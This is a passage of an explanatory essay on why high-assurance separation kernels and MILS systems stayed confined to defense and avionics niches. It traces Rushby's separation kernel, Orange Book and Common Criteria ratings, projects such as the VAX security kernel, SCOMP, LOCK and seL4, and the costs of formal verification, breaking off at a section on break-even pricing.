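# Why high-assurance separation products stayed confined to defense and avionics niches

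## Separation kernels, MILS and the ratings they were built to earn

A separation kernel is a small operating-system kernel that divides one computer into partitions, each with its own memory, processor time and devices. Information should pass between partitions only by routes that the designer listed in the kernel's configuration in advance. The idea dates from 1981. In the decades that followed, vendors and the US government built separation kernels and other systems with the same purpose, and submitted them to outside examiners for the highest security ratings available. The buyers were almost all armed forces, intelligence agencies and aircraft makers. The usual explanations for this narrow market are a shortage of buyers, high cost, slow evaluation, missing applications and the withdrawal of a government standard.

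### One computer, several secrets

Computers of the 1960s cost too much for most military offices to own one per classification level. Some offices alternated between Secret and Top Secret work on one machine, clearing it in between, and their security officers worried about what stayed in memory or on the disk. They wanted multilevel security, in which one system handles data of several classifications for users with different clearances. Ordinary file permissions cannot provide it. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a tutorial from 2005, describes a hostile macro in a word-processing file. When a user with a Top Secret clearance opens the file, the macro runs with that user's permissions and copies Top Secret documents to a place where the attacker can read them. The permissions allow this because the user could have copied the documents too.

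The standard way to stop a program from leaking classified data is the Bell-LaPadula model of the 1970s. It labels every program and file with a security level and enforces two rules that not even an administrator can switch off. A program may read only at or below its own level, and it may write only at or above it. A malicious macro running at Top Secret therefore cannot write to the attacker's Confidential file, and if it runs at Confidential, it cannot read Top Secret files.

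Such rules depend on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security policy to hold. The policy should hold even if code outside that base is buggy or hostile. A 1972 Air Force study had required the part that checks each access to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Designers called a kernel that met these conditions a security kernel.

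Keeping the trusted computing base small proved hard. The spooler, which queues print jobs, has to read jobs of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. It should delete a Confidential file after printing it, but deleting counts as writing, and a Top Secret program may not write to a Confidential file. Builders exempted the spooler from this rule, and every such exemption added another program to the trusted computing base. The ACCAT Guard, a device for passing messages between a more secret and a less secret system, had a worse version of this problem. A human officer had to approve each message on its way down, but the builders had put the Guard on a kernel that permitted flow only upward. All downward traffic therefore relied on exemptions, and verifying those took far more effort than anyone had planned.

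### Rushby's proposal

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, John Rushby (1981) blamed the difficulty of verifying secure systems on trying to make one kernel enforce one policy on everything. Once there are exemptions from that policy, he wrote, "we do not know what it is that we have to prove".

Rushby's remedy starts from a design in which each function runs on its own computer, or "box", and wires connect only the boxes that need to communicate. Most of the security comes from the absence of wires between the others. A few boxes, such as a file server, do sensitive work, and each can have rules suited to its job. Because a processor for every box is often too expensive, he proposed a kernel that imitates this arrangement on one processor, so closely that each program's environment is indistinguishable from a separate machine. The kernel keeps the boxes apart and provides the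 connections between them, but contains no labels, clearances or other security policy.

His example was a device that encrypts traffic leaving a secret network, and Rushby (2008), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, worked through it again in more detail. Cryptographers call the side with readable data "red" and the side with encrypted data "black". A packet arrives on the red side with a header, which holds the address, and a body. The device must encrypt the body. The header has to stay readable, because switches on the outside network need it to route the packet. So there are four components: red, black, a crypto unit, and a bypass that carries headers around the crypto unit. The configuration looks like this:

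| From | To | Permitted? | What travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Crypto | Yes | Readable data, for encryption |
| Crypto | Black | Yes | Encrypted data |
| Red | Bypass | Yes | Headers |
| Bypass | Black | Yes | Headers that passed the check |
| Red | Black | No | Nothing |

The policy for the whole device is that readable data must never reach the outside network. Red contains a full network stack and perhaps a commercial operating system, far too much code to verify, so the designer assumes it is hostile. Data can leave red only through the crypto unit, which encrypts it, or through the bypass, which checks that it looks like a legitimate header and forwards it only at a low rate. A hostile program could still hide a few bits in well-formed headers, and Rushby argued only that a fairly simple filter reduces this leakage to an acceptable rate. The design also depends on the permissions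 being intransitive. Red may send to the bypass and the bypass may send to black, but red may not send directly to black.

On a conventional system, the trusted computing base of this device would include the operating system, its utilities, the network software and the compiler's runtime library. Separation reduces it to the kernel, the hardware, the bypass, the crypto unit and its driver, and a minimal library that supports the trusted parts.

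A separation kernel can be tiny. Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment built an early one, the Secure User Environment, for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, and it took up about 5,000 words of memory. Its designers kept it small by giving every program a fixed place in memory and letting each one run until it gave up the processor itself. They also banned direct memory access, which lets a disk or network card write to memory on its own, because it bypasses the hardware's memory protection. These restrictions do no harm in a device with one fixed job, but a general-purpose computer could hardly work under them.

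Rushby also described how to prove such a kernel correct. Some communication is legitimate, and it is awkward to prove that no other channels exist, so he suggested cutting the legitimate ones first. Where two programs communicate through a shared object, the verifier gives each program its own private copy and then proves that the two are completely isolated. If they are, the shared object was the only channel. To define isolation, suppose the kernel carries out an instruction for red that takes the machine from state *s* to state *t*, and write red(*s*) and black(*s*) for what each program can observe of state *s*. Then red(*t*) must be exactly the state that a private red machine would have reached from red(*s*), and black(*t*) must equal black(*s*). Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next instruction, and together they deal with interrupts, which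 the verification methods of the time ignored.

Real processors fall short of this ideal. Rushby pointed to the cache, the fast memory that partitions on one chip share. A hostile program in a secret partition can empty the cache to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0, and a program in the next partition can read the bit by timing its own memory accesses. Engineers call this a covert channel. Rushby thought such channels persist partly because the needs of the mass market drive processor design, and that sharing caches among several cores made them worse.

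### From a kernel to MILS

MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security, is a method for building whole systems around a separation kernel. The designer first draws the components and the arrows between them as if each component had its own machine, then keeps splitting components until the ones that must work correctly are as small and simple as possible. A typical example is a guard, which checks messages before they leave a secret partition. After that, the designer decides which components will share a processor, a network or a disk, and partitions that do not need to be trustworthy can run Windows.

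Despite their similar abbreviations, MILS and MLS (multilevel security) designs differ considerably. A multilevel operating system has a single kernel that manages files, programs and devices at all classifications and compares labels on every access. Under MILS, a partition can work at a single level, and the separation kernel keeps no record of that level. Anything that crosses between levels goes through a guard or another component built solely for that purpose. A MILS system can still offer multilevel service, for instance through a file server that handles labels inside its own partition, but the proofs of the file server and the kernel no longer depend on each other. Rushby (2007), in *Compositional Certification for MILS*, complained that the older kernels had enforced either one policy, "too rigid to be useful", or several, "too complicated to be credible".

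MILS also had a commercial plan. Assurance, the evidence that a product's security functions work as specified, is a dominant cost in building secure systems. If many suppliers sold ready-made kernels, file systems and network components with this evidence attached, each new system could reuse it. In 2007 slides for a National Security Agency (NSA) conference, Rushby called for "open standards, large market, many suppliers". The plan also required evaluators to accept evidence about components as evidence about the system containing them. They had good reason to resist, since the most dangerous failures of complex systems tend to come from unplanned interactions between parts that each work properly. Rushby argued that MILS rules out those interactions, but he acknowledged that the official evaluation standard of the day did not approve this use of component evidence.

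### The two rating scales

Buyers needed the evidence summarized as a grade they could understand. The US government published its first scale in 1983 and revised it as the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), commonly called the Orange Book. It has four divisions and seven classes.

| Class | What a system in it offers |
|---|---|
| D | Failed to meet the requirements of any higher class |
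| C1 | Users can protect their own files from one another |
| C2 | Individual logins and audit records make each user accountable |
| B1 | Labels on data, with access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy; a search for covert channels |
| B3 | A trusted computing base small enough to analyze and test thoroughly |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with a formally verified design |

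Class A1 required the same security features as B3 and added only requirements for evidence. A vendor had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove it consistent. The vendor then had to write a formal specification of what the trusted computing base does and show that it agreed with the model, using formal proof wherever tools existed. The vendor also had to analyze covert channels formally.

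A1 required formal proof only for the design. Developers could show informally that the program matched its specification, for example by manually mapping parts of the specification to parts of the source code, backed by testing and attempts to break in. A programming error could survive these checks, and the criteria allowed for "a few correctable implementation flaws" to turn up in the tests. Proof down to the source code is listed under "Beyond Class (A1)", along with checks on compilers and hardware. The Department of Defense considered most of that section beyond the technology of 1985.

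At class B1 and above, the Orange Book also requires the trusted computing base to maintain labels. A bare separation kernel has no labels, so it fits the upper classes awkwardly, and the rating scale suited multilevel operating systems better.

The department meant these ratings to encourage manufacturers to make trusted systems widely available on the commercial market. It admitted that many people thought the ratings served only national security, a perception that would leave manufacturers with little motive to build such systems. Six years later, the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) found the same perception in the marketplace. A product line that sold only to defense customers therefore fell short of the department's goal, however well it served those customers.

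The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book around 1999 and separated what a product should do from how rigorously it has been checked, which the older classes had combined. A document called a protection profile sets the requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls. The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, indicates how rigorously a product has been checked. The German standards body DIN lists the official names of the first four levels as "functionally tested" (EAL1), "structurally tested" (EAL2), "methodically tested and checked" (EAL3) and "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" (EAL4). EAL5 and EAL6 add semi-formal methods, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. The scale is still current, and iTeh (2026), a seller of standards, describes the new edition as running from EAL1 to EAL7.

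An EAL means little unless one knows which requirements the examiners checked. Two products at EAL6 may defend against quite different attackers. Setting the requirements separately from the EAL also made room for separation kernels, since a protection profile could describe a kernel without labels. In 2007 the NSA issued such a profile, the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP), for kernels facing the most capable attackers.

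### What a rating permits

A machine running a rated product still needs accreditation before anyone may load secret data onto it. In an evaluation, an outside body examines a product against published criteria. Certification, in the Common Criteria sense, is the official statement that a particular version passed. Accreditation is an authority's decision that a particular installed system may handle particular data. In the US military of the Orange Book era, a senior officer, typically an admiral or a general, made that decision and was accountable for it.

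Older documents use "certification" differently. In the Orange Book, it means a technical check of one particular system in support of its accreditation. The Department of Defense warned that a successful product evaluation counted as neither certification nor accreditation, so a buyer of an A1 product still had to pay for the examination of the system around it. According to Cryptosmith, the product evaluation reduced that work because the examiners could rely on the features already evaluated without verifying them again.

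### Three claims inside one

The claim that high-assurance separation never left defense and avionics can refer to three things. The first is the products, meaning kernels and operating systems certified at the top of one of these scales. Sales and evaluation records can help test that version of the claim. The second is the assurance process. A company might never buy a certified kernel and still write formal specifications for its own software, or hire outsiders to examine it against published criteria. The third is the idea of separation, which is to divide a machine so that hostile code in one part cannot reach the rest. A commodity platform, meaning ordinary servers running Windows or Linux, could adopt that idea without a certificate or a proof.

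An obstacle to one of the three doesn't necessarily affect the others. For example, a frontier AI developer may want to keep its model weights from a hostile state. If evaluation takes years, the developer may be unable to use a certified kernel on its newest hardware, but its engineers could still partition their servers next month.

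## Too few buyers for the Orange Book's highest class

The simplest explanation for the narrow market is that vendors could supply class A1 assurance but too few buyers would pay extra for it. Poor sales alone do not establish this, because a buyer might reject an A1 system that is slow, outdated or missing a feature and still be willing to pay for assurance in a better product. Cases where buyers turned down more assurance in an otherwise similar product support the explanation, while cases where something else kept willing buyers from buying weaken it.

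### The climb that the authors expected

The belief that there was demand for such systems dates back at least to a 1972 Air Force study, which estimated that the lack of secure multilevel systems cost $100 million a year. The study assumed that the government would issue a specification and that capable suppliers would build to it. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), Steven Lipner called the study "surprisingly silent" about the commercial computer industry, for which the government was only one customer among many. Lipner had taken part in the study, and he later reviewed the Orange Book before publication and managed a project at Digital Equipment Corporation that aimed for class A1.

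By the late 1970s Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted manufacturers to build security into their normal products and sell them to anyone (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Under his plan, a new body at the NSA, later called the National Computer Security Center, would evaluate the products for free, but manufacturers would have to recover development costs from their customers.

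The Orange Book arranged its classes so that vendors could move up from one to the next. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write it and was the center's chief scientist, wrote in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its writers wanted a product at the top of one division to be able to evolve into the lowest class of the next, as from C2 to B1. The center's staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory controls, the label-based rules that users cannot override. According to Lipner, the staff expected vendors to get their existing products rated at C2, add labels soon afterwards, and meanwhile start the real work on B2 to A1 as the market grew.

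An early disappointment came in the lower classes. The drafters had named RACF, IBM's security add-on for its mainframes, as a typical C2 product, but in 1984 it earned only a C1. Lipner and Schaefer remember different reasons, though in both accounts IBM put performance ahead of the rating. Lipner remembers that RACF did not guarantee that new files would be free of data from deleted ones, because IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the system too much. Schaefer remembers a problem with audit records, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to turn off for speed.

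Lipner's table of completed evaluations gives the outcome for every class:

| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984 to 1998 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1% |
| C2 | 32 | 42% |
| B1 | 28 | 37% |
| B2 | 6 | 8% |
| B3 | 5 | 7% |
| A1 | 4 | 5% |
| All | 76 | 100% |

C2 and B1 account for 60 of the 76 evaluations, and the yearly totals also add up to 76. A product is counted again each time its vendor submitted a new version, and the count includes a few databases and network components. At least one of the four A1 ratings went to a set of network encryption devices, so operating systems received at most three in fifteen years.

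By 1990, seven years after the Orange Book came out, only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had finished an evaluation at B2 or above. Lipner attributed the shortage of highly rated products largely to "limited demand", from the government as well as from everyone else. IBM's decision to give up a B2 version of the Xenix operating system fits that explanation. IBM had built it for personal computers in the mid-1980s and had already paid for most of the work, but gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company that Walker had founded, rather than go on marketing it.

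### "C2 by '92"

The government then tried to create demand by mandate. In 1987 a federal committee on information security required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 in the next seven years. Evaluations peaked after the target date, with 28 in 1994 and 1995. Most vendors were submitting their standard operating systems, so a government office could hardly buy a commercial system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

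The order probably did improve ordinary software. In *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, Daniel Faigin (2013) argued that Microsoft had to strengthen Windows NT's security to meet C2, and today's Windows descends from NT. But C2 mostly concerns features and requires little evidence that they work. One of Faigin's readers, who had worked in the field in the 1980s, replied that the slogan "had no effect in terms of delivering system assurance". The reader added that many ratings applied only to configurations too limited for real use. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of Windows NT, whose C2 rating in the summer of 1996 held only for a stand-alone machine with its floppy drives disabled.

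The government could influence the market when vendors needed only to adjust products they already sold. The campaign did nothing for higher assurance and may have drawn attention away from it. Lipner found no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the center changed its emphasis, although some older ones did finish.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital was the last major vendor with a high-security evaluation under way. Its product was a kernel for its successful VAX minicomputers. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several complete operating systems on one computer as if each had the machine to itself. Customers could keep using VMS, Digital's operating system, inside these virtual machines, and the kernel would separate work at different classification levels.

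Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year was favorable. A research prototype was running by 1984. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. The developers worked in a locked laboratory and kept their main machine in a locked cage inside it, off the company's network, to stop anyone from planting a back door. They never completed the formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but they were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Full field testing at customers' sites began in late 1989, and Digital canceled the project on March 1, 1990.

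The people involved disagree about why. Paul Karger and colleagues, who built the kernel, told their side in *Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991). VMS ran on the kernel at 30 to 90% of its normal speed, and the test sites responded favorably. Karger and his colleagues reported significant demand, and blamed obstacles that had little to do with what buyers thought of assurance:

- State Department export controls on operating systems at B3 and A1 would probably have blocked many foreign sales.
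- The kernel did not support Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office. Digital had left it out to save development time, and potential customers complained.
- The kernel needed changes to the VAX processor that later VAX models did not adopt, so Digital could not simply move it to newer machines.

Lipner, the manager responsible, told Pottinger in 1993 that Digital had canceled the kernel because the market was too small. He judged that selling it at a loss would be worse than stopping. He agreed that the hardware was slow and expensive beside the newest VAX computers. He also thought that this type of product was outdated, because the kernel was for a large shared machine and customers had largely moved to workstations by 1990. Digital had plans to fix these problems, but he and his colleagues were not convinced that sales would ever cover the cost.

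Both sides therefore accept much the same list of defects, but they disagree about how many customers would have bought the system once Digital had fixed them. If Karger and his colleagues are right, a vendor with up-to-date hardware, a network connection and export licenses might have made money from an A1 system, and a later vendor should fix the product and lobby for licenses. If Lipner is right, Digital would only have lost more money by continuing, and a later vendor should not build such a system unless a customer pays for the development in advance.

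Digital never shipped the kernel, so there are no sales figures to settle the question. Praise from a test site is much weaker evidence of demand than an order, but Lipner was defending his own decision. It seems fair to conclude that too few customers would have paid for the years of work needed to catch up. This claim is narrower than the demand explanation, because customers' recorded complaints concern networking rather than the price of assurance. Lipner and Mary Ellen Zurko, one of Karger's coauthors, later returned to the project in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012), which draws lessons about access control, layering, minimization and the verification of assurance.

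Export controls reduced the number of possible buyers, whatever those buyers wanted. Karger and his colleagues called the rules "extremely onerous" and expected trouble with sales "even to close NATO allies". According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the government did not want foreigners to examine the systems in detail, and it worried that secure computers in the hands of adversaries would make American intelligence gathering harder. The highest classes, which cost vendors the most to reach, were therefore also the hardest to sell abroad. The controls also covered the software that the center had endorsed for formal proofs. Walker complained that the NSA made everyone convert these tools to run on Multics just as the world was moving to stand-alone machines, and then restricted who could use them.

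American agencies needed no export license, though, and they did not buy many A1 systems either.

### The A1 systems that reached users

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, was the first system to earn an A1 rating, in 1985. Honeywell originally designed it as a secure front end to connect terminals to a Multics mainframe. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, with another 10,000 lines of trusted software in C. In an interview with Pottinger, C. Bonneau put its sales at "under 30" and said it never broke even.

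Honeywell's next decision is the best evidence for the demand explanation. When the company decided to rework SCOMP for newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be for an A1 system than for a B3 system, and they said 5% at best. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for the lower rating. Since A1 adds only evidence to B3, this comparison nearly isolates assurance from everything else a customer might care about. The 5% figure was a forecast, however, and Bonneau was recalling it years later. It also covers only the step from B3 to A1. Customers who saw little point in that step might still have paid for the much larger difference between C2 and B3.

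BLACKER reached A1 under different conditions, because it had a buyer from the start. The Department of Defense sponsored this set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network, the Pentagon's own network, and the System Development Corporation began work on it in 1984. BLACKER received its rating in 1991, after about five years of evaluation. Its developers could survive a delay that might have ruined a commercial product. BLACKER shows that a committed customer could get an A1 system built, though it is little evidence of how many such customers there were.

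The third system, GEMSOS, is a general-purpose security kernel for Intel processors. Its developer, Roger Schell, had been the center's deputy director and a main author of the Orange Book. His company sells the kernel to other manufacturers to build into their products. Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) mentions uses in databases, cloud technology and secure Internet communications, but gives no sales figures.

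Accounts conflict over which product remains on the market, but each names only one. Lipner wrote that the only survivor was an updated SCOMP, which BAE Systems was selling as STOP-OS in 2014. Three years later, Aesec claimed that GEMSOS was the only security kernel still for sale. Lipner may have left out GEMSOS because he referred readers to the Common Criteria's list of certified products, and GEMSOS had earned its rating under the older scheme.

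### What buyers were turning down

The Orange Book required labels from class B1 upward, so a customer who wanted a thoroughly verified system had to take the military's classification scheme as well. The bundling was deliberate. Walker wanted a shorthand that "the average marketing guy, the average program manager" could understand. But as MacKenzie and Pottinger point out, the scale had no place for a system with simple functions and very strong evidence that they worked. Faigin similarly argues that multilevel security (MLS) needs high assurance but "high assurance doesn't demand MLS".

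The low sales are hard to interpret because a bank that turned down a B3 system may have been rejecting its labels rather than its assurance. Banks cared a great deal about security, but they worried more about unauthorized changes to their data than about disclosure, and they had no Secret or Top Secret clearances to enforce. By 1990, Lipner writes, it had become evident that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls. But MacKenzie and Pottinger found that civilian buyers felt they needed functions like those in division C and were not much concerned about that division's weak assurance. These buyers did not believe that they faced the same attackers as the military. Removing the labels might have won over some of them, but probably not most.

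Military users disliked the labels too. Schaefer had seen this during the Vietnam War with ADEPT-50, an early multilevel system used at the Pentagon. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file its author had opened during the session. Only people allowed to read all of those files could open the new one, so the list of permitted readers soon shrank to one person. The Naval Research Laboratory later tried the Bell-LaPadula rules on military email and found the result almost unusable. At the National Computer Security Center, Schaefer could not persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use any commercial product on the center's own list of evaluated systems. They avoided even the center's B2-rated Multics system.

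However, Schaefer recalls a large number of government contracts that specified an A1 product where B1 would have been enough, because the customers wanted the best system money could buy. At least one called for A2, a class dropped from the Orange Book before publication. But Bonneau told Pottinger that agencies often waived or weakened the strong security requirements implied by their requests for proposals, so these contracts are weak evidence of actual demand.

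Procurement rules could also stop an agency that wanted a highly rated system. The Air Force once tried to require a B2 system when Multics was the only one available. The procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because no other product could qualify in time. An agency could thus be unable to require a highly rated product until several vendors had built one, while vendors waited for agencies to require it. The Air Force wanted the product and presumably had the money, so the sale was not lost to indifference, though a single incident does not show how often this happened.

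Private companies were little more willing to pay, even after a demonstration. Before the Orange Book existed, Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation offered to break into clients' computers, hoping that the shock would persuade them to fund a proper redesign. Many clients did not believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their system. Even then they wanted quick patches, which generally introduced new holes. According to Schaefer, correcting the vendors' flaws would have cost more than any single client could afford. The vendors saw no overwhelming demand from their customers as a group.

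MacKenzie and Pottinger see a vicious circle. Building a demonstrably secure system and getting it through evaluation took years, so the product reached the market expensive and out of date. Cheaper, newer systems with less security then tempted government buyers. Low sales raised the cost of each copy, which drove away more buyers. The end of the Cold War made matters worse because shrinking defense budgets led the Pentagon to look for ordinary commercial products. If they are right, price and delay were partly responsible for the lack of buyers, and one cannot tell from sales alone how many customers would have bought a cheap A1 system that arrived on time.

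### Lipner's verdict and the case for A1

Lipner judges that the Orange Book failed if its goal was to create a rich supply of high-assurance systems, but did better if the goal was to get security features into ordinary products, though he doubts anyone can tell whether vendors would have added them anyway. He credits it with making vendors aware of security and with starting government evaluation of commercial products, which eventually became international. But researchers and vendors also spent effort on mandatory controls, formal models and excessive documentation, which he calls "blind alleys". He concludes that the negatives appear to outweigh the positives. The government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and neither its own agencies nor commercial customers valued the changes that the Orange Book required.

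Schaefer is more inclined to blame how the center applied the Orange Book. In his view, slow and overcautious evaluation drove vendors out because they could not predict what a rating would cost or when it would arrive. He still defends the seven fixed classes, and he regrets that, a generation later, essentially no commercial system in use offered protection equal to B2 Multics or GEMSOS.

Supporters of A1 reply that low sales are a poor measure of its worth. Aesec's main argument is that only A1 has substantial requirements against subversion, in which an attacker tampers with the protection software itself, perhaps during development or on the way to the customer. Customers would have trouble noticing the difference, since a subverted system can appear to work normally. Faigin, who has no product to sell, also thinks that people "don't pay for invisible assurance". If so, buyers may have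 undervalued A1 because they could not see what it did for them. The ratings were supposed to show them, but Honeywell's forecast suggests that they failed to do so for A1.

Evidence from actual attacks is inconclusive. Aesec quotes Schell's claim that at least half a dozen systems built on security kernels ran for years against hostile states without a single reported security patch. The record is impressive if complete, but these systems had few users, many of whom had reason to keep any failure secret. Lipner counters that by the late 1990s evaluated products were clearly faring no better under attack than others, but he was writing about commercial products, very few of which had come near the top of either scale.

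Schell also disputes the economics. He expects a new high-assurance kernel to take 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars to build and evaluate, but argues that a general-purpose one can then be used in many different systems, each of which would take only a couple of years. Those savings depend on having enough customers to share the kernel's initial cost.

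## What high assurance costs and how many sales would repay it

Schell's estimate of tens of millions of dollars for a new high-assurance kernel combines three costs. The first is designing, coding and testing the product, as with any other software. The second is producing the assurance evidence, such as formal specifications, proofs and covert-channel analysis. The third is the evaluation, including the examiners' fees and the time the vendor's staff spend answering their questions. All three are mostly fixed, so a vendor spends about as much whether it sells ten copies or a million.

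### The LOCK accounts

The developers of LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, kept unusually detailed records of these costs. The National Computer Security Center started the project in 1987 to meet or exceed the requirements of class A1. Honeywell won the contract, and in 1989 it spun the team off as Secure Computing Corporation. Federal contracting rules required staff to log their hours against more than 300 tasks, and government auditors checked the timekeeping system. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) sorts the records for 1987 to 1992. The table excludes hardware and program management.

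| Work | Labor hours | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements and planning | 28,848 | Building |
| Software in the trusted computing base | 64,448 | Building |
| Unix environment outside the trusted computing base | 18,250 | Building |
| Disk encryption software | 19,490 | Building |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | Building |
| Formal specifications, proofs and matching to code | 37,581 | Evidence |
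| Evidence for government approval of the encryption | 6,582 | Evidence |
| Total | 211,391 | |

The formal work added 58% to the cost of the software in the trusted computing base (37,581 hours on top of 64,448). All the evidence together added 26% to the cost of the whole software project. Smith thought 58% might be somewhat too high, because some of the planning and testing hours also belonged to the trusted computing base. But the figure understates the full cost of an A1 rating, because the team matched its specification to the code for only the data structures and two services, and never completed an evaluation.

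The team spent only 6,729 hours on the proofs and the covert-channel analysis, compared with 21,635 writing specifications and lemmas (intermediate results that a proof relies on) and 9,217 matching specifications to code. However, 61% of the formal text consisted of lemmas that the proof software needed and a human reader did not. The software was so slow that one mathematician ran three proofs on three machines at once. The team also had doubts about its soundness and found proofs written for other mathematicians to read more useful.

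Schell told Smith that LOCK's numbers were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, notably BLACKER, and concluded that the LOCK team had not carried out the A1 process correctly. In his talk *TCSEC*, Smith (2013) replied that Schell had no documents to support this and that peer-reviewed papers on LOCK contradicted him. Smith was also unsure what Schell had seen on the other projects. Nobody can settle the matter without BLACKER's accounts, and LOCK did have some unusual features, including a separate processor that made every access decision, so the 58% is best treated as the record of one project.

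### What the formal work caught

The LOCK team found 68% of the known flaws in its multilevel security mechanisms through formal work, which took 47% of the hours spent on all flaw-finding activities. Integration and testing took 34% of the hours and found 11% of these flaws. The comparison slightly understates the value of testing, which had a low priority in what was then a research project. When the developers later tested access between security levels systematically, they found many flaws that everyone had missed.

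Between 1992 and 1994 the company spent about another $9 million turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between Secret and unclassified networks. Roughly half of the development effort went into improving reliability and performance, because the formally assured kernel had been too unreliable for serious use. Over 90 days the developers, testers and assurance staff reported about 205 flaws in the guard. Only 24 of them, or 12%, concerned multilevel security, the kind that formal work could detect (the paper's abstract gives 14%). The assurance team found 39 flaws of all kinds, or 19%, while doing between a third and a half as much work as the testers.

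The formal evidence did not replace ordinary quality work, so the vendor had to pay for both. The evidence also covered less than a customer might have assumed. Like the ACCAT Guard, the mail guard had to send messages down to a less secret network, so its application software bypassed the multilevel rules. The proofs showed that the system enforced those rules except where privileged software ignored them. Smith wrote that this "rendered the formal analysis irrelevant" until later releases added a specification of the guard's own behavior.

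### Cost per line, from seL4 onward

The developers of seL4, a small general-purpose kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA, proved properties of the program itself, whereas LOCK's mathematicians had proved properties of a design. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes machine-checked proofs that the C code behaves as specified, that the compiled binary matches the C code, and that the kernel enforces access control.

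The usual figure for this work is $362 per line of code, but accounts differ on what it includes. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) presents it as the cost of the correctness proof alone and adds $78 per line for the security proofs. The seL4 team's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) gives a total of under $400 per line for design, coding and the correctness proof, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains seL4, estimates the whole effort, including research and tools, at about 25 person-years. At 1,800 hours a year and $150 an hour, that is $6.75 million, or nearly $780 for each of the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines. The group thinks it could repeat the work in less than 10 person-years.

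In *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, Gligor, Perrig and Basin collected figures for later systems. The table lists them alongside the figures for seL4 and LOCK.

| System | Cost per line | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional product at EAL6 | $1,000 | Industry rule of thumb for design, coding and certification |
| seL4 | $362 | Proof of the code; by one account, design and coding too |
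| Small kernel for separating input and output | $225 | Comparable formal methods, at $300,000 per person-year |
| LOCK | $132 | Coding and formal work on the design, at $150 an hour |
| Ironclad | $128 | Applications verified down to assembly language |
| EverCrypt | under $40 | A cryptographic library |

Gligor and colleagues concede that the systems differ in complexity and design, and their developers in skill, but call the downward trend "unmistakable". The figures are hard to compare directly. LOCK's formal work accounts for only $49 of its $132, far below seL4's figure, because the team proved much less about each line. A cryptographic library also doesn't have to handle interrupts or schedule hostile programs, as a kernel does. The figures suggest that proof became cheaper between 2014 and the early 2020s, but we can't tell from them how much cheaper it became for a kernel.

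A comparison with an unverified kernel helps a vendor more. The seL4 team says its kernel cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an earlier research kernel from a similar environment. Potts and five colleagues estimate that a second effort like seL4 would cost about $200 per line, comparable to ordinary software of the same kind. Three of the six worked for General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel, and the other three for NICTA. Two years later, the seL4 blog still described matching the cost of ordinary software as an aim.

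Developers can also verify less code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an autonomous Boeing helicopter whose engineers put seL4 underneath the mission computer's software and left the camera software in an unverified Linux partition. Attackers who started with full control of that partition could not escape it. The engineers needed assurance only for the kernel and a few trusted components, and the article claims that such systems cost less than traditional testing. The method works only when separation, alone or with a few small components, provides the security the customer wants.

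### The examiners' fees

The National Computer Security Center evaluated products without charge, but the third cost was still unpredictable. Secure Computing had expected the NSA to pay for LOCK's evaluation, but according to Smith the agency was not "institutionally prepared to do that when the time came". The young company worried that evaluators would demand expensive revisions to documents the government had already reviewed. It gave the documents directly to customers, who used them in their own accreditation decisions.

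Under the Common Criteria, vendors hire accredited commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, gathered sample costs from the US program, and Smith reproduces its range of $150,000 to $350,000 for EAL4. The 44,163 hours spent producing LOCK's assurance evidence would cost $6.6 million at $150 an hour, so the laboratory's fee would be 2 to 5% of that. This comparison understates the cost of a high-assurance evaluation, since EAL4 is only moderate assurance and higher levels require more examination. Still, the fee alone is unlikely to have kept a vendor with substantial sales away from EAL4.

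Many vendors still avoided evaluation. Smith used product reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004 to estimate that only 3 to 6% of security products had been evaluated, though the share was nearer 20% for firewalls. Some vendors made evaluation part of their marketing and kept submitting products. Others tried it once and gave up, which Smith attributed to "too much cost for too little benefit". With a fee of this size, the small benefit probably mattered more than the cost.

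### Break-even

A vendor can recover a fixed cost by adding a premium to the price of each copy:

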